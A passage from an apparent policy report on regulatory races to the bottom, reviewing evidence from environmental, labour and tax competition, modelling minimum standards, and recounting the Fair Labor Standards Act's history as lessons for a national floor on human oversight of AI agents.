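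The survey grew out of a 2008 conference, where the congressman Barney Frank described how effectively businesses fought new rules by claiming they would have to leave. Naomi Lamoreaux asked whether Congress had any way to assess these threats, and Frank answered that it needed scholars' guidance. Lamoreaux writes in *Antitrust Regulation* that she and Bruce Carruthers were surprised by how few actual races they found. They also concluded that historians had overstated the most cited example, New Jersey's competition for company charters from 1889.

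More often, they found that local political pressures led to different rules in different places, with no general weakening of standards. Where rules did become more alike, governments had usually agreed on a common standard or copied each other.

A race may not require firms to actually move. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) point out in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* that politicians who merely believe that lax rules attract investment could start one, so even an empty threat to leave can work. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, cites his own survey of senior officials in US state environmental agencies, almost half of whom thought that enforcement mattered to companies choosing where to build.

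### Telling rivalry from imitation

Suppose Ohio and Indiana both cut factory inspections by a fifth in the same year. Ohio may have been competing with Indiana to keep its factories from leaving. But a recession may have shrunk both states' budgets, or Ohio may have learned from Indiana that fewer, better-chosen inspections work just as well. *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article, gives other reasons for state laws to converge. Companies ask for rules they already know, compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and a state with mainstream rules runs less risk of federal intervention. The similar laws on advanced AI models in California and New York fit these explanations better than a race to the bottom, since both laws add duties.

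To look for rivalry, researchers usually estimate an equation of this form:

*a state's enforcement = δ × the average enforcement of its rivals + the state's own characteristics*

If δ is 0.5, a state cuts its enforcement by 5% when its rivals cut theirs by 10%. The equation is hard to estimate because states react to each other, so Indiana's enforcement affects Ohio's and Ohio's affects Indiana's. Researchers therefore predict Indiana's enforcement from facts about Indiana, such as its income and population, and test whether Ohio responds to the predicted part. This also helps filter out shocks that hit both states. The method works only if Indiana's income and population affect Ohio's enforcement only through Indiana's enforcement, which is doubtful for neighbours that trade heavily.

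Even a reliable estimate of δ shows only that states react to each other, which they would also do if they were learning from their neighbours. The direction of the reaction is more informative, because a state in a race to the bottom follows laxer rivals and ignores stricter ones, while a state that is learning may follow either.

### Pollution inspections in American states

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested for this pattern in the enforcement of three federal laws, on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste, from 1985 to 2000. The federal government sets the standards, and the states do most of the enforcement. In 2003, state agencies carried out 96% of the inspections under the water law. For each state and year, Konisky calculated the number of inspections per regulated facility and, separately, the number of warnings and penalties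 per facility.

He found clear evidence that states react to the states they compete with for investment. But they responded to stricter rivals as well as laxer ones, whereas a race to the bottom requires them to respond mainly to laxer ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2006), he found that some states weakened their enforcement in response to economic competition and others strengthened it.

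Averages could hide a race among the most vulnerable states, so Konisky's companion paper on state susceptibility grouped states by how exposed they were. He treated states in the same economic region as rivals and gave populous ones more weight. In a race, the states whose factories could move most easily should have reacted most to their rivals. Their reactions were not statistically significant in any of the six sets of estimates, while those of states with less mobile factories were significant in five.

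Comparing states by the size of their economies gave the theory modest support. In three of the six sets, only the states with smaller economies reacted, changing their enforcement by 7–14% when their rivals changed theirs by 10%. If every state answered a 10% cut with a 14% cut, enforcement would soon collapse everywhere. That didn't happen, so it is easier to believe that these states reacted than that they reacted as strongly as estimated.

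Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found something closer to a race in the enforcement of surface-mining rules. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was laxer. This is surprising because coal deposits can't move to another state, though companies can choose where to mine next. Studies of firms' pollution-control costs suggest otherwise. Fredriksson and Millimet, in a second 2002 paper, found that states followed competitors with stricter policies but not those with laxer ones. Arik Levinson (2003) found no convincing evidence that competition between states intensified in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave them more control.

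These states were all subject to federal standards that they could not weaken, so enforcement was the main thing they could relax. The studies therefore can't show that enforcement weakens more easily than written law.

States did change written law where they were free to. Many have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which stop their own environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) compared when states adopted these laws and how much the laws covered, and concluded that economic competition between states drove their spread.

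### Environmental standards in Europe

In *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, Holzinger and Sommerer tracked 17 written environmental standards, such as limits on car exhaust and on zinc in factory wastewater, in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Of the 918 changes they recorded, 865 made a standard stricter and 53 made one laxer.

Even 53 is too high a count of loosened standards, because 16 of these changes came from a new EU method of testing car exhaust, which raised the permitted figure without permitting more pollution. Without them, laxer changes make up about 4% of the total. On the other hand, Holzinger and Sommerer counted any first standard as an improvement, however weak.

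This count is strong evidence against a general race to the bottom in the text of environmental law. It doesn't cover enforcement or show how any country reacted to a rival. Competition could also have slowed the rise in standards, which researchers call regulatory chill. Holzinger and Sommerer add that when competition was imminent, governments looked for a common international standard. Most of the countries belonged to the EU, which could set binding standards for all its members. As in the US, the evidence comes from places that already had a way to prevent a race, so it can't show what they would have done without that safeguard.

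Cost may also explain why governments have not raced to weaken pollution rules. Vogel and others argue that, in all but a few industries, these rules have cost too little to make rich countries choose between competitiveness and the environment, and that labour costs are much higher. Human oversight of AI agents consists largely of staff time, so its costs may be closer to those of labour than to those of pollution control.

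### Labour standards across countries

In a working paper, Davies and Vadlamannati compared workers' rights in 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. The index they used covers 37 types of violation, of which 21 concern the law, such as a ban on strikes, and the rest concern practice, such as breaking up a legal union. They estimated how each country's score responded to a weighted average of the other countries' scores. The table shows how far a country's score fell when that average fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation).

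| Countries with more weight | Whole index | Practices | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger economies | 3.8% | 3.0% | No clear effect |
| Higher income per person | 6.1% | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| More open to trade | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Davies and Vadlamannati prefer the first row, partly because the estimates behind the second imply that countries overreact to one another. In all three rows, countries reacted more in their practices than in their laws, though only slightly more in the third. When larger economies are given more weight, countries that started with weak standards reacted far more than those with strong ones. The published version, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), covers 135 countries and reaches the same broad conclusions.

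The result depends on how the model accounts for events that affect every country at once. Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for a steady trend over time. When they instead adjusted for each year separately, which would capture the effect of a worldwide recession, the estimated reaction turned strongly negative, as if countries raised their standards when others cut theirs.

They have a good explanation for this. Suppose three equally weighted countries score 10, 20 and 30. The averages of the other two are then 25, 20 and 15, so within a single year the strongest country always faces the weakest average, even if no country is reacting to the others. This makes the negative estimate easy to dismiss, but it doesn't make the positive one reliable, because a steady trend can't account for a sudden debt crisis that weakens unions in many countries at the same time.

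Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, redesigned Davies and Vadlamannati's test. The earlier test counted every country as a rival, weighted by its wealth, size or openness, and did not separate the effects of falling and rising standards. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi defined rivals as countries that export similar products and gave more weight to large exporters, reasoning that Cambodia watches China more closely than China watches Cambodia. They then looked only at countries whose rivals' labour practices had just deteriorated. The reaction was indistinguishable from zero in both of their samples, one of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other of 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

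The study also tested for regulatory chill by checking whether countries improved their labour practices after their rivals did, and found no evidence of such a chill. Across many alternative versions of the analysis, the main sign of a race was weak and appeared when the study sorted exports into ten very broad categories. One category combines wood products with steel, so this sorting probably misidentifies which countries compete with each other.

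Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's first sample uses the same underlying labour data as Davies and Vadlamannati, so the two papers disagree mostly because their designs differ. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test better separates a race from other kinds of influence, but it covers only competition for export markets. Davies and Vadlamannati were interested in competition for foreign investment, and governments may compete for factories even if they don't cut standards to help exporters. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi acknowledge that their finding may not extend to investment.

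### Corporate tax

The evidence for races to the bottom is strongest in company taxation. Holzinger and Sommerer, who found no race in environmental rules, accept that competition over taxes on capital drives rates down, citing five studies from 2005 to 2008. Davies and Vadlamannati are more cautious, noting that most of this research covers developed countries and that some of it finds that when tax rates fall in one country, they fall in others. As with labour standards, researchers usually compare each country's rate with a weighted average of the rest. One study that Davies and Vadlamannati cite found that countries in Latin America and Africa compete in tax holidays, periods in which a new investor pays little or no tax.

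When governments compete on tax, they change the written rule itself. A tax rate is a published number that investors can compare across countries, and a multinational can often shift its profits to a low-tax country without moving its staff. Many governments have since agreed on a global minimum tax to limit this. The quality of human oversight is much harder to compare, so a government that wanted to attract developers of AI agents might find it more useful to advertise that it has no rule than that it has a slightly weaker one.

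### Whether enforcement erodes first

Limited evidence suggests that enforcement weakens before written law does. Of these studies, only Davies and Vadlamannati's measures both, and its results show which reacted more strongly, not which changed first. They found that countries that had ratified international conventions on union rights had better labour laws but worse practices. Governments may have passed good laws to look respectable and then ignored violations. But workers with stronger legal rights may also file more complaints, which would make practices look worse in the index.

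There is still good reason to expect governments to weaken enforcement before they weaken the written rules. A legislature has to vote in public to repeal a protection, while an agency that inspects less may attract no attention. Governments seem likely to weaken the written rules first when companies choose a location by comparing those rules, as they do with tax rates.

Governments could easily keep many human oversight rules on the books but stop enforcing them. A law might require a trained person who can stop an agent, but an inspector could accept a job title as proof or never visit. The EU's AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities, so member states could enforce the same law differently. Using Konisky's measures, a law could partly remedy this by requiring each authority to publish its inspections and penalties per regulated company every year. These figures would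 reveal an authority that had stopped inspecting, but not one that inspected badly.

They would also let researchers look for a race in AI law. Konisky used 16 years of comparable records from nearly every state, and Davies and Vadlamannati used 18 years of records from 148 countries. California's law on advanced AI models took effect only in January 2026, so a comparable test of AI rules is probably years away.

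The studies also cover only competition between governments for investment. They don't measure whether a country loosens its rules for fear that a rival will dominate AI, or how often firms reduce their own checks to keep up with competitors.

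## What a minimum standard is and when it stops a race

A minimum standard is a floor that firms and governments may exceed but not go below. People often confuse it with a uniform rule or a ceiling. Suppose Congress wants a person to approve any action by an AI agent that could cause serious damage. Under a floor, every state would have to require approval at least before an agent deploys code to customers' servers, and California could also require it before an agent deletes data. Under a uniform rule, every state would require approval for deployments and for nothing else. Under a ceiling, no state could require approval for more than deployments, and a state could choose to require none.

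All three can make state laws look more alike, but they affect competition differently. Economists have worked out the difference most fully for taxes.

### A minimum tax and a uniform tax

*Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of different sizes whose residents can shop across the border when the tax there is lower. If the countries compete, the smaller one sets the lower rate. In the model, a minimum tax anywhere between the two competitive rates benefits both countries, but a uniform rate in that range hurts the smaller one.

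An example with invented numbers shows why. It uses the simplified version of the model in *Limits to Competition* (Agrawal, 2024), reduced from three places to two. People in the large country buy 12 units of a taxed good, and people in the small one buy 6. Each time the gap between the large country's tax and the small country's lower tax grows by 1, one unit of sales moves to the small country. Each government wants the most revenue it can get, which is its tax rate multiplied by the units sold on its territory.

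If the small country cuts its tax by 1, it gives up 1 on each of 6 units at home. The large country gives up 1 on each of 12, and either cut attracts the same number of foreign shoppers. The small country therefore has more reason to undercut. The large country's best reply is (12 + the small country's rate) ÷ 2, and the small country's is (6 + the large country's rate) ÷ 2. Both countries are making their best reply only when the large country's rate is 10 and the small country's is 8.

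| Rule | Large country's tax | Small country's tax | Units bought across the border | Large country's revenue | Small country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 64 |
| Uniform rate of 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 108 | 54 |
| Minimum of 9 | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 110.25 | 67.5 |

Under the uniform rate, the small country loses its foreign shoppers, who brought in 16, and collects only 6 more from its own. Any uniform rate between 8 and 10 would leave it worse off, since it could collect at most 60. Under the minimum, the small country also has to charge 9, but the large country, whose tax was already above the minimum, faces less undercutting and raises its tax to 10.5. The small country stays cheaper, keeps most of its foreign shoppers and earns more from each.

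The result depends on the assumptions that governments care only about revenue, that taxes move purchases without reducing the total, and that goods cost the same in both countries before tax. In *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, Yaşar (2025) found that when pre-tax prices differ, a uniform rate can help the small country and a minimum rate can reduce a country's revenue.

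The number of countries matters too. In Agrawal's model of three countries, a minimum always helps everyone if most of them are small, but it can hurt a small country with two much larger neighbours. Suppose a country with 2 units of sales lies between two with 14 each. Without a minimum, its neighbours charge 5.8, and it charges 3.4 and collects about 23. With a minimum of 5.8, the small country collects only about 21, because it made most of its money by undercutting both neighbours.

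A minimum also doesn't have to be the best available policy. Agrawal points out that if competition has pushed every rate too low, the competitive rates are a poor guide for setting the minimum. In the two-country example, a minimum of 12 would raise even more revenue for both governments than a minimum of 9. But more revenue doesn't necessarily mean more welfare, since shoppers pay the tax. Kanbur and Keen concluded that the best response to easier cross-border trade may be to do nothing.

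The comparison between taxes and oversight is loose, because a higher tax raises money for a government, while a stricter oversight rule reduces accidents and may drive firms away. But once a minimum standard has raised a laxer neighbour's requirements, a state has less reason to fear losing firms to that neighbour, so it can more easily keep a strict rule or tighten it. A uniform rule would take that choice away. It would also remove the laxer state's whole advantage, giving that state good reason to block the rule.

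### What an oversight floor could fix

A minimum standard for human oversight has to set a specific requirement, and there are at least four options. It could list the actions that need a person's approval. The list would have to be short, because people who see too many prompts approve almost everything. If 20 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex were deployments or deletions, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in a little over three hours, far less time than it would take to click through all 10,000.

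A floor could also specify who may stop an agent, for example by requiring a named person with authority to halt it without asking the team that wants the work done. It could limit how many agents one person watches. For example, a minimum of two people per car would have prohibited Uber's cut to one in its test cars, which the NTSB criticised. Finally, it could require firms to record what their agents do and keep the records. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed don't do this now.

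Two laws already fix some of these things, though neither was written for coding agents.

| What a floor could fix | Possible rule for a coding agent | EU AI Act, Article 14 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person approves every deployment to customers' servers | Two people confirm a match by remote biometric identification | A person corroborates a dismissal based mainly on an automated system |
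| Power to stop | A named person can halt the agent alone | Overseers can override the system and stop it | The employer can't use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate |
| Workload | One person watches at most ten agents | No number | No number |
| Records | The firm logs every action and keeps the log for a year | Other articles cover record keeping | The worker gets a written notice |

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

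Most of these duties leave the amount of oversight open. The measures have to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a regulator or court will have to decide whether one person may watch fifty systems. The rule on remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, sets the clearest number. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) acts on it. Even this rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate, although a false match could do a lot of harm in these areas.

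California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers far fewer decisions but is more specific about what a person must do. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the employer can't use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. The worker must also receive a written notice naming someone to contact.

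The act sets a minimum that employers can exceed by having people make every decision from the start. Unions can also bargain for different rules. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's analysis written before the act was signed, a collective agreement can replace the act's rules if it expressly waives them and provides its own protections.

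The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and penalties. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said in a press release from Senator McNerney's office that the bill would make California the first state to require human oversight of decisions that affect a worker's pay or livelihood. In 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader version that also covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors.

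SB 947 concerns decisions about workers, and Article 14 probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, such as one that repairs a payment page. But SB 947 shows that a legislature can require a human check in terms an employer can follow. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that in the same week Newsom also signed a ban on lawyers handing core work entirely to AI, and that a few other states are working on laws like SB 947.

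### How large the fine has to be

A minimum standard doesn't constrain a firm that ignores it. Keen (2002), in *Some international issues in commodity taxation*, similarly distinguishes people who buy abroad because the tax is lower from people who arrange to pay no tax anywhere, and argues that economists have paid too little attention to the second group. A minimum tax reduces the gain from shopping abroad, but only enforcement can deal with people who don't pay at all.

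In the two-vendor example, a vendor that drops oversight gains *s* + *k* − *h* = 2, which is the sales it takes plus the cost it saves, minus its own loss from accidents. If the law requires both vendors to keep their oversight, each can still gain 2 by cheating while the other complies, so the expected penalty for cheating must be more than 2.

Suppose inspectors catch a cheating vendor with probability *p* and fine it *F*. A vendor that cares only about its average profit will comply if the expected fine exceeds the gain:

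*p* × *F* > *s* + *k* − *h*

If cheating gains a vendor 2 units and is detected 10% of the time, the fine must be greater than 20 to deter it. The whole market is worth only 12, and a vendor that cheats alone earns 7. If 7 is the most it can pay, inspectors have to catch cheats more than 29% of the time. A government that regulates small firms with few assets therefore needs frequent inspections, because it can't collect a fine large enough to deter cheating when inspections are rare.

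Anything else that reduces the gain from cheating also reduces the fine needed to deter it. If keeping oversight brought a vendor 1 more in sales from cautious buyers, a fine above 10 would be enough. In an assurance game, even a small fine can work if it convinces each vendor that the other will comply.

A fixed penalty can easily be too small to deter violations. SB 947 provides for a civil penalty of $500 per violation, according to CDF Labor Law. In a hypothetical case, reviewing a proposed dismissal takes a manager four hours at $60 an hour, or $240. If the $500 penalty were the only risk, an employer would save money by skipping the review unless the state caught at least 48% of skipped reviews.

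But the labor commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement. If reinstating the worker would cost the employer another $5,000, a detection rate above about 4% would be enough. Detection is also easier here than in most cases of weak oversight, because a dismissed worker knows about the dismissal and has every reason to complain. When a developer stops watching an agent on its own servers, there may be nobody outside the company to complain. But an employer that skips the review may also skip the notice telling the worker that a machine made the decision.

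### Floors for developers and for deployers

Regulators also have to choose which firms a minimum standard applies to. One company may develop an AI agent and another may deploy it, and both can make it safer. The developer can build in a stop control and an action log, and the deployer can train staff and decide which actions need approval. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this arrangement and found that a weak standard for the deployer alone can make the final product less safe.

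In the model, the developer first chooses a level of safety, and the deployer then adds to it or leaves it as it is. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

The following worked example is not from the paper. A developer and a deployer split revenue equally, and each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2. Each firm therefore receives 1 per unit, whoever added it. Adding *x* units costs a firm 0.5 × *x*², so each firm adds safety until the next bit costs as much as it brings the firm, which happens at 1 unit. The developer builds 1 unit, the deployer adds 1 more, and final safety is 2. Each firm earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

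Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to deliver safety of at least 1.6, which is below what the firms already achieve. The developer can now skip safety work entirely, because it knows the law will make the deployer reach 1.6 alone. It then earns 1.6 at no cost, which beats 1.5. The deployer pays 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28 and keeps only 0.32, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

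| Floor | Developer builds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 on the deployer | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 on the deployer | 0.26 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |
| 1.2 on the developer | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.48 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 on the developer and 2.5 on the deployer | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.78 | 1.66 |

Only floors between 1.5 and 2 cause this damage. A lower floor changes nothing, because the developer still earns more by building 1. A floor above 2 raises safety, but the developer contributes just enough to stop the deployer from leaving, and takes all the profit. A regulator who looked only at the final product would call the floor of 2.5 a success, even though it leaves the deployer with nothing to gain from staying in business.

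Floors on both firms raise safety and make both better off. The firms couldn't reach the same result by agreement. If the developer built 1.2 and trusted the deployer to bring the product up to 2.5, the deployer would add only 1 and stop at 2.2, because it would earn 1.7 instead of 1.66. The developer would then earn 1.48, less than the 1.5 it gets by building 1, so it wouldn't build 1.2. Laufer and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma inside the supply chain and suggest it may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

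In the paper's own example, which uses smaller numbers, floors on both firms raise each one's payoff from 0.19 to 0.25 and double the product's safety. The paper also proves that, with costs of this kind, some weak floor on the deployer alone will always backfire as long as both firms get a share of the revenue, and that some pair of slightly higher floors will always help both. In simulations of almost 50,000 games in which firms choose performance as well as safety, floors also backfired when they were just below the level of safety the firms would have chosen anyway and fell mainly on the deployer.

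The model has no rival developers, so it doesn't show how a floor affects a race between them. It also assumes that customers pay for safety. They may pay for a reliable stop control, but probably not for approval prompts. Firms in the model always obey the floor or leave the market. The model does show that a floor can reduce the effort of a firm it doesn't cover, even with no competitor involved.

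SB 947 binds employers but not the companies that sell them automated management software, a structure that creates a risk in the model. The risk may be small, because employers can make their own demands of vendors through contracts, which are not possible in the model. CDF Labor Law advises employers to check whether their vendor contracts cover transparency, access to data and help with compliance.

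The AI Act spreads the work of oversight more widely. Under Article 14, the developer builds in some measures, and the deployer carries out others according to the developer's plan. But the article allows "either one or both" types, so a developer might leave most of the daily work to its customers. It would still have to supply a system that people can monitor and stop, which limits how much it could leave to them.

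### Conditions for stopping a race

A minimum standard stops a race to the bottom only if it requires more than rivals would otherwise do, someone can check compliance, it covers all the rivals, and it leaves them no easy substitute for the cuts it prohibits.

A floor binds if it requires more than competitors would otherwise do. In the tax example, a minimum of 7 would change nothing, because the countries already charge 8 and 10. Governments sometimes adopt such floors on purpose. According to Keen, wine-exporting countries kept the EU's minimum taxes on wine low or zero. A law requiring coding agents to have a stop control would probably not bind either, because users can already interrupt them, but a duty to keep logs would. A floor can also be so high that it forces vendors to pay for oversight that costs more than the accidents it prevents.

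An inspector can easily check some parts of oversight by pressing a stop button, reading a log, or counting the agents assigned to each person. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists duties under Article 14 that are much harder to test, such as overseers remaining aware of their tendency to trust AI output too much. A firm can show that its staff attended a course on this tendency, but it can't easily show that they remember it at the end of a long shift. Regulators may be tempted to base minimum standards on whatever they can count, and such standards can miss the quality they are meant to protect.

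A minimum standard that binds only one rival can leave that rival worse off than no standard. If the law applied to vendor A alone, A would keep its oversight while B dropped its own, and A would earn 0 instead of the 2 it earned when both cut their checks. By contrast, in Agrawal's tax model with three places, the third place raises its tax when only the other two agree on a common rate, and total revenue is usually higher than under a minimum for all three. The third place follows because each government does best by raising its own tax when others raise theirs. A vendor that gains by dropping oversight whatever its rival does has no such reason to follow.

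The last condition is the hardest to meet, since a minimum standard covers one thing and competitors can change others. Revesz made this point about states that cut taxes once they can no longer loosen pollution rules. If vendors of AI agents have to keep a human approval step and respond by cutting prices or improving the agent, the people the step protects lose nothing. But if they instead give each reviewer less time to read, the step stays in place and protects those people less.

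## The Fair Labor Standards Act as a national floor

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 created the first lasting national minimum wage in the United States, limited the working week and restricted child labour. Congress wrote it partly to stop states from competing by offering cheap labour. Economists have studied the Act for decades, so there is evidence on how a floor meant to stop a race to the bottom worked in practice.

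### Why states would not act alone

In the early twentieth century, cotton mills in New England competed with southern mills that paid lower wages, ran longer hours and hired younger children. In the 1920s Massachusetts limited women in factories to 48 hours a week, while North Carolina allowed 60. Much of the industry moved south. *Assault on the Low-Wage Economy* (Wu 2025), a working paper, reports that southern mills employed 77% of the country's cotton workers by 1937.

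In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the government told the Supreme Court that when a state tried to limit child labour, its mill owners objected that they could not compete with a neighbouring state that had no such limit. The government thought the owners were probably wrong that child labour was cheaper. But the owners believed it and kept telling legislators so, and states postponed or relaxed their laws as a result. Davies and Vadlamannati argued much later, about labour standards, that politicians can start a race to the bottom because they believe a threat.

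A state could not easily protect itself by banning its neighbour's goods. Even if Massachusetts kept out cloth made by young children, its mills would still compete with that cloth in New York, in Ohio and at the ports.

The government's account fits regulatory chill better than a collapse of standards. Every state had some child labour law by 1918, and North Carolina already barred children under 12 from factories. The government said some states had repealed good laws, but it complained at least as much that others had defeated or delayed new ones.

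Most of the 28 state minimum wage laws that preceded the federal one were ineffective, according to the economic historian Andrew Seltzer's *Causes and consequences of American minimum wage legislation, 1911-1947* (1995), because legislators set the wage below what employers already paid, made the penalties trivial or never tried to enforce the law. Seltzer argues that voters liked the idea of a minimum wage but didn't check whether it worked, while big business opposed only laws that did. A legislator could therefore please both groups with a weak law. A law on human oversight of AI agents could be weak for the same reason, since few voters would know whether anyone was watching the agents.

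### The first federal attempt

In 1916 Congress tried to set a national standard through its power over trade between states. It barred factories from shipping goods to another state if, in the previous 30 days, they had employed children under 14, or had employed children of 14 or 15 for more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week or at night. A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop the law, and in *Hammer* the Court sided with him by five votes to four.

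Justice William Day, for the majority, held that making goods is not commerce, even if the maker plans to ship them. Congress could ban shipments of things that did harm when they arrived, such as impure food, but cloth made by children was as harmless as cloth made by adults. He also rejected the argument about unfair competition between states. Many local laws give one state an economic advantage over another, he wrote, and the Constitution did not give Congress "a general authority to equalize such conditions". Otherwise, he reasoned, Congress could also equalise women's wages and hours.

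Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that the power to regulate trade includes the power to prohibit some of it, whatever the effect inside a state. In his view, North Carolina could run its factories as it liked, but sending their products across its border went beyond its own affairs. He saw no reason why Congress could ban shipments of strong drink but not of "the product of ruined lives".

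Congress next taxed firms that used child labour, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. In December 1932 Senator Hugo Black of Alabama returned to the first method with a bill to bar certain goods from interstate commerce, as Newman describes in *Fair Labor Standards Act (1938)*. A 1933 law led to wage and hour limits for individual industries, but the Court struck that law down in 1935.

### What the 1938 Act contained

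The U.S. Congress (1938) opened the Act with a finding that labour conditions too poor to maintain a minimum standard of living spread from state to state through commerce and are "an unfair method of competition". This put the theory of the race to the bottom into law and gave Congress a reason to act that did not depend on sympathy for the workers.

The minimum wage started at 25 cents an hour on 24 October 1938, rose to 30 cents a year later and was due to reach 40 cents in 1945. Employers could still ask people to work long weeks, but had to pay one and a half times the normal rate for every hour beyond 44. That threshold fell to 42 hours in 1939 and 40 in 1940. Industry committees could recommend a higher wage sooner, and in 1939 cotton mills had to start paying 32.5 cents.

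Congress prohibited employers from breaking the wage and hour rules, and it prohibited anyone from shipping goods to another state if any worker who helped make them had been underpaid. Employers also had to record each worker's wages and hours. A deliberate violation could bring a fine of up to $10,000, and a second conviction could bring six months in prison. For child labour, Congress reused the 30-day shipping ban from 1916 and raised the usual minimum age to 16.

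The Act also left stricter laws in force. If a state or city sets a higher minimum wage or a shorter working week, employers there must follow it, and no employer may use the federal minimum to justify cutting a higher wage. People now disagree about whether Congress should include a similar clause in a law on AI.

### United States v. Darby

Fred Darby made lumber in Georgia and sold much of it in other states. Prosecutors charged him with paying less than 25 cents an hour, not paying for overtime and failing to keep records. A federal court in Georgia, following *Hammer*, threw out the charges because it thought Congress had no power over manufacturing. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Darby* (1941).

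The government argued that no state could require much better conditions than its competitors, and that the Constitution stopped states from keeping out goods made under worse ones. Darby's lawyers replied that a problem all states share is not necessarily a national one. Every state has traffic jams, but Congress can't write a traffic code for every city. They also warned, as the majority had in *Hammer*, that a power to remove differences in wages would let Congress remove any advantage one region had over another.

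Justice Harlan Stone, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Congress could ban shipments of lumber to other states because they are commerce, and that Congress's motive was not for the Court to judge. He also upheld the direct rule on wages, because sawmill owners don't know which boards they will sell out of state and a rule that covered only those boards would be unworkable. Congress could also suppress a kind of competition that it considered unfair, and Stone did not try to decide whether low wages had really caused a race. The Court overruled *Hammer*.

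Congress could therefore very probably set a national floor for oversight of AI agents, since companies sell agents across state lines. The powers of individual states are less settled. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. This suggests that states have more room to ban goods made under poor conditions than the government claimed in *Darby*.

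### Who wanted the Act and who fought it

President Franklin Roosevelt and some labour leaders pushed for the Act. *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2000), a history from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that most of the business community opposed it, other labour leaders opposed it or delayed it to win concessions, and southern Democrats often sided with Republicans. Northern businessmen who feared southern competition were among its strongest supporters, according to Teaching American History's *Speech on the Fair Labor Standards Act*. They had little to lose, since fewer than 3% of industrial workers outside the South earned less than the proposed minimum, compared with nearly 20% in the South.

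Samuel McReynolds, a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, called the bill "a tariff against southern goods" and said that southern workers would lose their jobs. Wu's data for 1937 show why McReynolds worried. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two.

| Industry | South's share of workers | South's share of wages | Average southern pay as a share of pay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
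| Cotton goods | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Furniture | 24% | 18% | 70% |
| Men's clothing | 9% | 6% | 65% |
| Lumber | 49% | 32% | 48% |
| All manufacturing | 16% | 10% | 58% |

Supporters of the Act and McReynolds explained these gaps differently. Lucy Randolph Mason of the National Consumers' League told Congress that poor conditions in one area drag down standards in others. If she was right, a floor would protect workers in both regions. But the South also had many poor farmers who wanted factory jobs at almost any wage. If that was why pay was low, a floor would take some of those jobs away. Both explanations can be partly true. The smaller gap in cotton fits Mason's account, since northern and southern mills competed most directly in that industry, but it may also reflect the industry codes of 1933, which had raised southern wages.

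Southern protests led Congress to lower the bill's first-year minimum wage from 40 cents to 25 and to require officials to consider the South's lower living costs and higher freight rates before recommending a higher wage, according to Professional Roofing's *A struggle for fair labor standards*. Seltzer found in *The Political Economy of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (1995) that the House also dropped a proposed board with discretion to set wages and chose a flat rate instead. The flat rate was easier to enforce because employers could not dispute the amount.

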